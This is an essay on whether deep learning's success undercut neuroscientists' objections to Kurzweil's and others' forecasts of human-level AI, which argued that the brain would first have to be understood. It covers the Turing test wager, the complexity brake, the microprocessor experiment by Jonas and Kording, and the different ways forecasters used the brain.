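# Whether deep learning's success made brain-understanding objections to AI forecasts obsolete

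## The forecasts and the objections before deep learning

The brain-understanding objection is that human-level AI, a machine that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, is far off because building it requires knowledge of the brain that nobody has. Neuroscientists and other critics raised this objection in the 2000s and early 2010s, most often against the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had put dates on human-level AI and expected scientists to work out how the brain operates in time to meet them. AI then began to improve quickly through deep learning, a method that used little detailed neuroscience. Whether this progress proved the critics wrong depends on what each side wrote, because Kurzweil's forecast had several parts and his critics attacked only some of them.

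Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. According to a profile in Time, he built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, worked on speech recognition and music synthesizers, and received the National Medal of Technology in 1999. His 2005 book was a best seller, and most of the argument since has been about it.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and devices the size of a personal computer to have the same power by about 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both the hardware and the software, computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In the questions and answers accompanying the book, he set the singularity, the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced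 people to follow, at 2045.

These dates had hardly changed in four years. In *One Half an Argument*, a 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil predicted that hardware equal to the brain would cost $1,000 by 2020, that the software would follow "around 2030", and that a singularity would come in perhaps 2040 or 2050.

The hardware dates came from extrapolating the falling price of computation until it met an estimate of how much computing a brain does. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning by the research group AI Impacts, notes that Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the software of intelligence "even more critical". By 2005 he believed that informed observers had largely accepted the hardware forecast and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms.

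Kurzweil chose the Turing test as his sign of success. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass for human, and if judges cannot reliably pick out the machine, it has shown human-level intelligence. Turing left the details open, so Kurzweil had to fill them in when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. The stake was $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

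*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out demanding rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Nobody has to tell the truth, so the computer may claim to have had a childhood. *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) put the standard more simply, saying that the computer would have to communicate through text at least as competently as a person.

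The bet's rules allow a "computer" to use any technology as long as it contains no biological neurons, a clause that matters more now than it did in 2002. Kurzweil could therefore win with a machine whose design used no brain science, even though brain science was his reason for expecting to win.

### The road through the brain

In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil argued that the software for human intelligence would come from reverse-engineering the brain, that is, finding out how it works well enough to build a machine on the same principles. He ruled out both writing the software "link by link", as in a giant expert system (a program made of hand-written facts and rules), and running a huge simulation of evolution until intelligence emerged. He expected reverse-engineering to involve "hundreds of regions, each with different methods", but not necessarily a model of every neuron. He said engineers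 could replace a cluster of neurons with an algorithm that did the same job, often with much less computing, and he held that earlier work had already shown the project to be feasible.

By 2005, Kurzweil counted models and simulations of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. He wrote that all of the regions would be understood in detail within two decades. According to AI Impacts, he thought this would happen in time because researchers quickly turn new data into working models, and because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases of scans and models both double every year. Understanding, on this reasoning, should grow at roughly the same pace. AI Impacts added that the argument suggests software will develop fast in some sense, but that Kurzweil never put that speed into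 years or compared it with the speed of hardware development.

The forecast looks almost modest if one only counts regions. Going from two dozen to several hundred takes about four doublings, and he allowed twenty years for them. But counting regions is a good measure of progress only if the remaining regions are about as hard as the first ones, and if having a model of a region amounts to understanding it.

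For human-level AI, he wanted to use the brain's methods rather than copy a particular person's brain. Those methods would enlarge what he called the toolkit of AI. His book lists neural networks, the basis of deep learning, as already part of that toolkit, alongside expert systems, genetic algorithms and several other techniques. He expected whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of one person's brain made from a scan of its structure, to come later, in the 2030s.

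Kurzweil's own essay on the wager, also from 2002, adds a second stage. In this essay, the machine is a hierarchy of self-organizing systems, which adjust their own connections in response to what they take in. Its design comes largely from reverse-engineering the brain. The machine then learns by reading human literature and the web.

Someone could be wrong about where a machine's design would come from and still be right that the machine would acquire most of its knowledge by reading. Kurzweil did not separate these two forecasts, since he expected both to come true. The neuroscientists' objection concerns the design, and gives no reason to think that a machine with a suitable design could not learn from a library.

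Kurzweil's account of the design also changed. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), which interviewed him about his next book, he said that the neocortex, which makes up about 80% of the human brain, "all runs the same algorithm". He described a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns to recognize a pattern and is repeated some 300 million times. He admitted that this went against the spirit of much neuroscience. If he was right, there would also be far less to discover than if hundreds of regions used different methods. Yet his date for a working artificial brain was still 2029, which suggests that the date had never depended on the details of how to build one.

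Other people expected AI to learn from the brain too. In February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering made "Reverse-engineer the brain" one of its 14 grand challenges for the century. The text, which Modha (2008) reprinted in full in *Reverse-engineer the brain*, attributes part of AI's slow progress to designers who paid little attention to real brains, as aeronautical engineers had paid little to birds. The comparison is an odd one, because the aeroplanes flew anyway. The text adds that the secrets of living brains may offer the best guide to building artificial ones. This support was not wholly independent of Kurzweil, who is on the committee list in the National Academy of Engineering's *Grand Challenges for Engineering*. But the list also includes Larry Page of Google and the geneticist Craig Venter, and the challenge shows that Kurzweil's approach was respectable. Henry Markram,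 a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said much the same. In Scientific American's *The Ultimate Hack* (2009) he reported that scientists had begun to build detailed models of mouse, rat, cat, primate and human brains.

### The neuroscientists' reply

In *The Singularity is Far*, David Linden (2011), a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepted most of Kurzweil's reasoning. He agreed that processors, scanners and sequencing machines were improving exponentially and that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system. But he denied that understanding grows along with the data. He thought it was growing only linearly, and that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight".

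His main evidence was the human genome. Sequencing had become enormously faster and cheaper, and biologists had learned useful things from it, such as that humans have fewer genes than expected and regulate them in more complicated ways. But nobody could look at the finished sequence and see how a fertilized egg becomes a baby. The deeper advances, such as the discovery that chemical changes to DNA can silence genes, had come slowly, from small-scale science. He thought brain research was going the same way. The Allen Brain Atlas maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, but by Linden's account it had produced few sudden insights.

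Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, two neuroscientists who study consciousness, discussed the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008). The worm has 302 nerve cells, and scientists published its complete wiring diagram in 1986, including about 6,000 chemical synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other). More than two decades later, Koch and Tononi wrote, there was still no working model of how this nervous system functions. The worm is a better example than the genome because its wiring diagram was complete and scientists still did not understand how the system worked. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and a couple of hundred trillion synapses, whose strengths keep changing.

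Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and skepticism, doubted that the remaining work on understanding the brain would be as easy as the work already done. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (Novella, 2010) comments on a dispute between Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers. Novella granted Kurzweil's point that the genome project had sped up and finished early. But decoding the last tenth of a genome is no harder than decoding the first tenth, whereas in speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, he thought each further gain in accuracy took far more work than the one before. He expected brain research to be like speech recognition. Researchers had made the most progress on the easy areas, such as the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field. For abstract thought, nobody knew how a pattern of connections amounts to a word. Novella considered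 it "utter folly" to set a date for solving the problem, because nobody even knew how complex it was.

Novella's criticism is stronger than Linden's because it doesn't depend on a growth rate. If the size of the task is unknown, even a fast rate of progress doesn't yield a date. Linden's straight line and Kurzweil's exponential curve both describe a quantity that neither man measured, and it isn't obvious what the unit would be. AI Impacts similarly observed that settling the disagreement would take better measures of progress in neuroscience and a better idea of how relevant that progress is to software.

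None of these critics thought the task impossible. Linden believed that scientists would eventually solve the brain's mysteries, and Novella (2008), in *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, thought it highly likely that they would reverse-engineer the brain within the century. Linden believed that he spoke for the vast majority of brain researchers, but the field was not unanimous. Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, described excitement among researchers and a sense that they were beginning to understand the brain's circuits, though he added that modellers had so far managed only networks of a few thousand neurons.

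The critics also attacked different forecasts. Linden's essay is about nanobots, microscopic robots that Kurzweil wanted to send into the brain, and about uploading a mind to a computer by the late 2030s. Koch and Tononi wrote about conscious machines. Neither essay directly addresses Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test in 2029, but their arguments apply to it because he had also tied that forecast to understanding the brain. Later in 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised the objection directly against forecasts of human-level AI.

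The day after Linden's essay appeared, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, conceded that understanding of the brain was growing linearly but replied that it might not be needed, since perhaps one could scan a brain in enough detail and reproduce the details in a computer. This approach still depended on copying a brain. Koch and Tononi relied on the brain less. They thought it more plausible to start from an abstract, mammal-like architecture and let it evolve than to simulate a brain, and they praised the vision systems of Tomaso Poggio at MIT, in which layers of neuron-like elements learned to sort real-world images. These systems rivalled the best machine vision of the day but were brittle, and did worse when moved from cloudy New England to sunny Southern California.

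### Neural networks, training and the change in 2012

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, usually applies a simple rule to the sum (such as turning negative values into zero), and passes the result on. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last gives an answer, such as a score for "dog". A network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

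Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which usually start out random. Take a single unit with inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.3 too low. Training raises each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. If each increase is a tenth of the error times the input, the weights become 0.53 and 0.16 and the output becomes 0.85, which halves the error. In a deep network, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how changing each weight, in every layer, would affect the final error. The computer then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples.

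To run this procedure, an engineer needs examples, a way to score mistakes, a suitably designed network and enough computing power, but doesn't need a theory of how the brain recognizes a dog.

The idea was decades old by 2012, but for most of that time neural networks were one technique among many, and rarely the best. In 2008 Koch and Tononi called image understanding one of AI's great unsolved problems, noting that programs read ZIP codes on envelopes reasonably well but failed utterly at much less constrained tasks. They correctly expected programs that could label thousands of common objects "very soon". In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, using graphics chips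 made for video games. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15% of the time, against about 26% for the best rival team. The training method was already established, but the quantity of data and computation was new. Within a few years most of the field had switched to deep learning.

Researchers then applied the same method to text. A network processes part of a passage and predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights according to how wrong the prediction was. Training repeats this over more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Programs trained this way are called large language models. Their training looks much like the education Kurzweil described in 2002, but nobody designed them by reverse-engineering the brain.

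Koch noticed the change early. By then head of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, he wrote in *Proust among the Machines* (Koch, 2019) of ever more powerful machine-learning algorithms and expected machines with human-level intelligence in the coming decades. His doubts in 2008 concerned conscious machines and this forecast concerned intelligent ones, so he was not retracting what he had written about the roundworm. But the forecast no longer depended on first having a working model of the worm. If machine learning can produce human-level AI without one, does an objection based on how little anyone understood the brain still hold?

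## The objection, premise by premise

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Allen supported brain research and had founded the Seattle institute that produced the Allen Brain Atlas. According to the excerpts in *Existential risk from AI*, he and Greaves supposed that a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming". The economist Robin Hanson replied to them in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* on Overcoming Bias, quoting their belief that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

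### Three routes to the software

Allen and Greaves wrote about the singularity and Kurzweil's date for it, 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) restates their case as an argument about human-level AI. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
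3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.
4. Engineers are unlikely to be able to duplicate a brain by 2045.
5. AI researchers are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045.
6. So there will be no human-level AI by 2045.

Kurzweil accepted step 1, and the dispute begins with step 3. Allen and Greaves thought that meeting Kurzweil's date would take a massive acceleration in the understanding of "every facet of the human brain", and they saw no sign of one. They argued that neuroscience advances irregularly, like cancer research or nuclear fusion. Unpredictable insights interrupt long stretches of slow laboratory work, and a new theory sometimes forces scientists to reopen questions they thought they had settled. AI Impacts lists three of the discoveries they had in mind: long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use),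 the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself.

They supported step 4 with a comparison to birds, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* (2011). A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also needs to know how the parts function together. Similarly, a scan could record every neuron's location and connections without revealing how each one responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists had already met this problem with the roundworm, because they had its complete wiring diagram but no working model.

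Readers now tend to forget step 5. Allen and Greaves did consider AI not based on the brain, and allowed that AI research might be the route to the singularity. But they thought existing programs were far too narrow and lacked, for example, the ability to infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. They expected the AI route to need many more discoveries and some new "Nobel-quality theories", and they didn't expect those theories to arrive on an exponential schedule.

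The argument works by elimination, so it depends on the list in step 2 being complete. The list covers nearly everything, including deep learning, if "equivalent to a brain" means as capable as a brain, but if it means organized like a brain, the list leaves out machines that do the same work in some other way. The wider reading is fairer to Allen and Greaves, but it also makes step 5 harder to defend, because they have to rule out every kind of AI that someone might invent in 34 years.

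Even if each route is unlikely to succeed, that also doesn't make human-level AI unlikely. If each of the three routes independently had a 20% chance of success by 2045, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so human-level AI by 2045 would be nearly an even bet. Allen and Greaves could reply that the chances are not independent, since the same obstacle slows all three routes.

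### The complexity brake

They called that obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they typically need more and more specialized knowledge to describe it, and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. The passage printed in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) cites as evidence that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons. With each advance, researchers also see how much more there is to find out and have to revise what they believed before.

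This is a claim about pace. Allen and Greaves said that the increase in complexity would end one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws, but they denied that it would end in the foreseeable future. Their claim is a little stronger than Linden's, since they thought that each further step in understanding took more work than the last.

Loeb (2015), a neural engineer at the University of Southern California, later made much the same argument with a different comparison in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*. He pointed out that while transport was progressing from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers were discovering that the universe was far larger than anyone had supposed. Similarly, he wrote, chip makers were close to fitting as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, just as neuroscientists were learning that a single neuron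 does vastly more than a transistor.

AI Impacts thought the article gave too little support for its claims about rates of progress, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. As in the dispute between Kurzweil and Linden, nobody had measured progress well enough to say how strong the brake was or whether scientists would understand the brain by a particular year.

A deeper difficulty is that the brake slows understanding, and an engineer may not need to understand very much. Loeb conceded almost in passing that dense artificial networks of "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive and would probably make whole professions obsolete, even if nobody improved on them. He still expected something resembling human intelligence to come only later, if at all. But having granted that crude neurons could do so much, he needed a separate argument for why they would not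 produce that intelligence too.

Allen and Greaves argued that the complexity brake also slows AI research, which makes sense only if AI improves through discoveries about cognition. A programmer who must write down how people judge balance or recognize a joke will run into one complication after another. If a network can learn the same ability through training, its builders can make progress without working through those complications themselves.

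### The replies of 2011

Within a week or so, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had paraphrased the title of his 2005 book but appeared not to have read it, since the article cited only a 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics of his earlier work, who had told him that Moore's law would end, that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. This is a fair complaint about Allen and Greaves's reading, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil's answers were right.

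He also argued that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that concerning the brain. Plenty of commercial software is bigger. If the design is that small, the complexity that neuroscientists keep finding must consist largely of repetition and the effects of learning. The argument limits how much design there can be, but it is a much weaker guide to how long the design will take to work out, because a short set of instructions can produce a result that is very hard to explain. Linden had already made this point with his example of the fertilized egg.

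Others replied that nobody would need to understand the brain at all. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) answered Allen as he had answered Linden, by arguing that a brain could be scanned instead of understood, and added that scanners were improving exponentially. Allen had objected that a scan must capture how the brain functions as well as how it is built. Cannon agreed, but saw no reason scanners couldn't capture both, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging. That example was optimistic, because the technique tracks blood flow and averages over a great many neurons at once.

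Hanson's version was more careful. On Overcoming Bias, he turned the comparison with birds around, arguing that a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly. He said engineers a century ago worked out the principles of flight and built planes because that was much easier than simulating a bird, so it doesn't follow that anyone must understand brains in the abstract before copying one. In a later interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him how engineers could copy what scientists couldn't explain. Hanson said they would only have to know how each type of cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement works. So he and Allen agreed that a scan alone is not enough, but disagreed about how hard it would be to learn what the cells do, which is a question for experiment.

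In a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter thought Allen too focused on replicating human intelligence, and guessed that by the time a machine could make the inference about the tightrope walker, human-level AI would probably be close. Another brought up the statistician Leo Breiman, who had described two cultures of data analysis. People in the first assume a model of how nature produced the data and check how well it fits, while people in the second use any algorithm that makes accurate predictions on data it hasn't seen. The builders of deep networks belong to the second culture, so this commenter was close to the method that later succeeded, but he was thinking of algorithms that reconstruct the wiring of a mouse brain from images, as a step towards copying brains.

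Most people on both sides of Allen's argument were choosing between the same two options. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, another LessWrong text, distinguishes whole brain emulation, which would use the software that evolution has already invented, from other forms of AI, which require people to invent intelligence anew, to varying degrees. Training a network on data fits neither description well, because the engineers don't copy a brain or work out for themselves how to do most of what the trained network can do.

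### What it means for an objection to be obsolete

Suppose a guest promises to be at dinner by 7:00 because she is taking the 6:10 train. Her host points out that no trains are running that evening. She arrives at 6:50 in a colleague's car. The host was right that her reason was bad, but her forecast still came true.

An objection can become obsolete because events refute it, or because it no longer bears on the forecast even though it is still true. Anyone who calls the brain-understanding objection obsolete should say which they mean. The answer depends on how much the objector claimed.

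The host could have made a stronger claim, either that the train was the only way to come or that a flood had cut off the house from every direction. Arriving by car disproves both of these claims, but his remark about the trains is still true. Writers on AI have made objections of all three strengths, often without distinguishing between them.

**The objection to the date** is that Kurzweil's argument for his date fails because understanding of the brain doesn't grow as fast as data about the brain. Linden and Novella both objected to the date. Whether the objection is true depends on what has happened in neuroscience. Deep learning doesn't affect it, since a program that writes good essays is no evidence that anyone has worked out the cortex. But if human-level AI arrives without anyone first understanding the brain, the objection won't help us predict when.

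**The brain requirement** is that human-level AI cannot exist until people understand the brain. Deep learning threatens this claim more directly than the others. Neural networks do descend from a simplified picture of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, but the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls that picture "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. If Cobb and Zador are right, these systems drew on little knowledge of the brain, and some of it was wrong. Strictly, only a human-level machine would refute the brain requirement. Until everyone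 agrees that one exists, a defender can say that the abilities still missing are the ones that need brain science. But that claim is narrower than the original, and it narrows further each time a trained network acquires one of those abilities.

**The theory requirement** is that every route to human-level AI, whether or not it goes through the brain, depends on a scientific theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves moved between this claim and the brain requirement. In one place they demanded an understanding of every facet of the brain, and in another they wrote that without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" nobody could create the software. Their argument needs the theory requirement, because only a general requirement explains why AI research should be as slow as neuroscience. Allen and Greaves thought that AI without a model of the mind would take too long, but some critics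 today go further and hold that it is impossible.

Deep learning bears on the theory requirement through step 5. AI researchers have got as far as they have without a new theory of cognition, so they didn't need one to get there. A defender might reply that the "Nobel-quality" discoveries did come, because John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. But they did that work in the 1980s, long before Allen and Greaves said that new theories were needed, and it concerned how networks can store patterns and learn from data, which is far from an account of how people think. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a better candidate for a discovery that AI still lacked in 2011. However, it is a network design, and its inventors didn't derive it from a theory of cognition.

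### Testing the step from data to understanding

The objection to the date rests on a claim about neuroscience, and some evidence supports the critics. Kurzweil was right that the data would grow. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago, and that they have reconstructed the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain. That increase in recording capacity is a doubling roughly every four years. Kurzweil had counted on a doubling every year, though he was measuring different things.

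Researchers can't easily test on a brain whether more data leads to understanding, because nobody has the right answers to check the results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to something engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and nearly identical to the one in the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of some of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors they found. They had used this wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

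The simulation gave the two scientists the kind of access to a chip that neuroscientists would like to have to a brain. They could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at any moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and could disable any part. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in a few small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

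In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to part of the brain, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a particular game may or may not need while it starts up, but a neuroscientist with results like these might wrongly conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

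The other methods also produced results that looked like findings:

- An algorithm for sorting cells by their connections divided the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.
- Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. The ones that Jonas and Kording singled out had no direct role in setting the brightness.
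- When they averaged the activity over patches of the chip, they got rhythms much like those that researchers record from brains, but these were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of whether past activity in one part helps to predict activity in another (Granger causality) correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

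The most ambitious analysis in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who knew only about them would not know how the chip adds two numbers.

Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data was in no way sufficient for understanding, at least with the methods then in use. They cautioned that a brain is not a processor, that they had recorded only the first moments of each game, and that newer methods of analysis might do better. But some differences between the chip and a brain make the result more worrying for neuroscience, because the chip is far smaller, has one kind of part where the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and behaves the same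 way every time.

Kurzweil could answer that the methods will improve along with the data, which is possible but changes his argument. The two scientists who studied the chip thought the most obvious help would have been better theories, because a researcher who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. The pace of understanding would then depend on when somebody has the right idea, and Allen and Greaves had said that such ideas don't arrive on schedule.

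The experiment also gives some support to Cannon and Hanson. The wiring diagram allowed a perfect simulation of the chip, and nobody had to know what an adder was to run it. But the people who built the simulation already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Jonas and Kording noted that neurons are partly random and far more complex, and that neuroscientists could not yet measure how each one responds. So the experiment makes it more believable that one could copy a brain without understanding it, but it does not answer Allen and Greaves's objection to the brain scan.

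Near the end of the paper they turned to deep learning. Researchers had made some progress in explaining how networks classify images, but more complex networks were still completely opaque. The two authors took this as a hint that the brain may also be hard to understand if it learns in anything like the same way. The remark bears differently on the theory requirement, because by 2017 engineers were building working networks without being able to explain how they worked, even though they could inspect every connection.

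## Three uses of the brain in forecasting: existence proof, measure of computing power, blueprint

Some forecasters of human-level AI were waiting for neuroscience and overrated what it would deliver. This can seem true of forecasters in general because critics mostly wrote about Kurzweil, the best known of them. But a forecaster can use the brain in three quite different ways, and the brain-understanding objection has much more force against some of these than others.

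The brain can serve as an existence proof. Three pounds of matter running on about 20 watts already produces intelligence, so no law of nature rules out a machine that does the same. The only neuroscience this argument requires is the premise that the mind depends wholly on the brain, which Linden, for one, accepted. The argument doesn't show when such a machine will be built.

The brain can serve as a measure of computing power. The forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second and works out when computers will match that rate at an affordable price. This method requires rough counts of neurons, connections and signals, but not an understanding of what the signals accomplish.

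Finally, a forecaster who treats the brain as a blueprint wants to copy its design, which requires knowing its mechanisms. Of the three uses, the brain-understanding objection threatens this one, because the forecast depends on neuroscientists explaining those mechanisms first.

People often shift from one use to another. Kurzweil opened his 2005 chapter on reverse-engineering by quoting, among others, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who called the brain an existence proof and concluded that engineers could learn to build new systems by borrowing ideas from it. Perhaps they could, but the brain's existence doesn't show that copying it is the easiest way to build an intelligent system.

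### What five forecasters wanted from the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) used the brain almost entirely as a measure of computing power. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to have this power in the 2020s.

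Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second when playing chess, or a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weaker than it seems, because he had no independent evidence for that efficiency.

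Moravec drew almost nothing from the brain's design. He noticed that programs for reading printed text had started with hand-made rules but came to learn everything from examples as computers got faster, and he expected other programs to follow the same path. He imagined large computers at a factory processing huge training sets to produce settings that the manufacturer would copy into many robots. That is close to how AI companies now train and distribute their models. He also didn't think AI's slow progress showed that researchers lacked a theory of mind. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 they had mostly worked on machines that performed about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

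In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the brain as a measure of computing power and partly as a blueprint. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower estimate. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result down to 10¹⁷. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He proposed software that imitated the brain's basic principles, which would require discovering its learning rules and the cortex's structure at birth.

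Bostrom suspected that there was not much to find out. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can learn another's job, the genes probably don't contain a separate design for each job. This partly answers the complexity brake, because a brain could be very complicated in its details and still have grown from a few simple rules. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

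AI did take off in 2012, but not in the way Bostrom had expected. He had written that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he thought a more biologically realistic learning rule might do better. The network that won the ImageNet contest had about 650,000 units and learned by backpropagation. Bostrom was also less confident than his title suggests. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50%. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he called it almost certain that computers would reach human-level power well before 2050, but found it much harder to predict when the software would be ready.

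Kurzweil used the brain in all three ways. In his 2005 book, he estimated that reproducing what the brain does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that copying the behaviour of every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹. He also relied on the brain as a blueprint, since he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering it.

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity, however, came from using the brain as a measure of computing power. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy as much computing power by the mid-2040s. The computing capacity added each year would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts could not see why a billion should be the threshold. Allen and Greaves attacked the 2045 date by arguing that neuroscience was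 too slow. Kurzweil did accept that the singularity depended on progress in neuroscience, but he calculated the year from estimates of hardware.

Whole brain emulation seems to be the purest use of the brain as a blueprint, yet its advocates claimed to need little understanding of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom took this position in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), before Hanson defended it against Allen. In their account, an emulation requires a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This would take a great deal of detailed measurement, and nobody knows how much detail matters. Their estimates of the required computing power range from about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ for a model of individual molecules.

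Kurzweil had a different reason for simulating brains, which was to understand intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that, in a conference talk that year, he denied that anyone planned simply to emulate a brain and call it AI. The reporter asked whether replicating something at a very low level would reveal its higher-level structure, a doubt that Jonas and Kording's study of a chip later strengthened. This doubt matters for Kurzweil's argument but not for Sandberg and Bostrom's, because only his relies on simulation to produce understanding.

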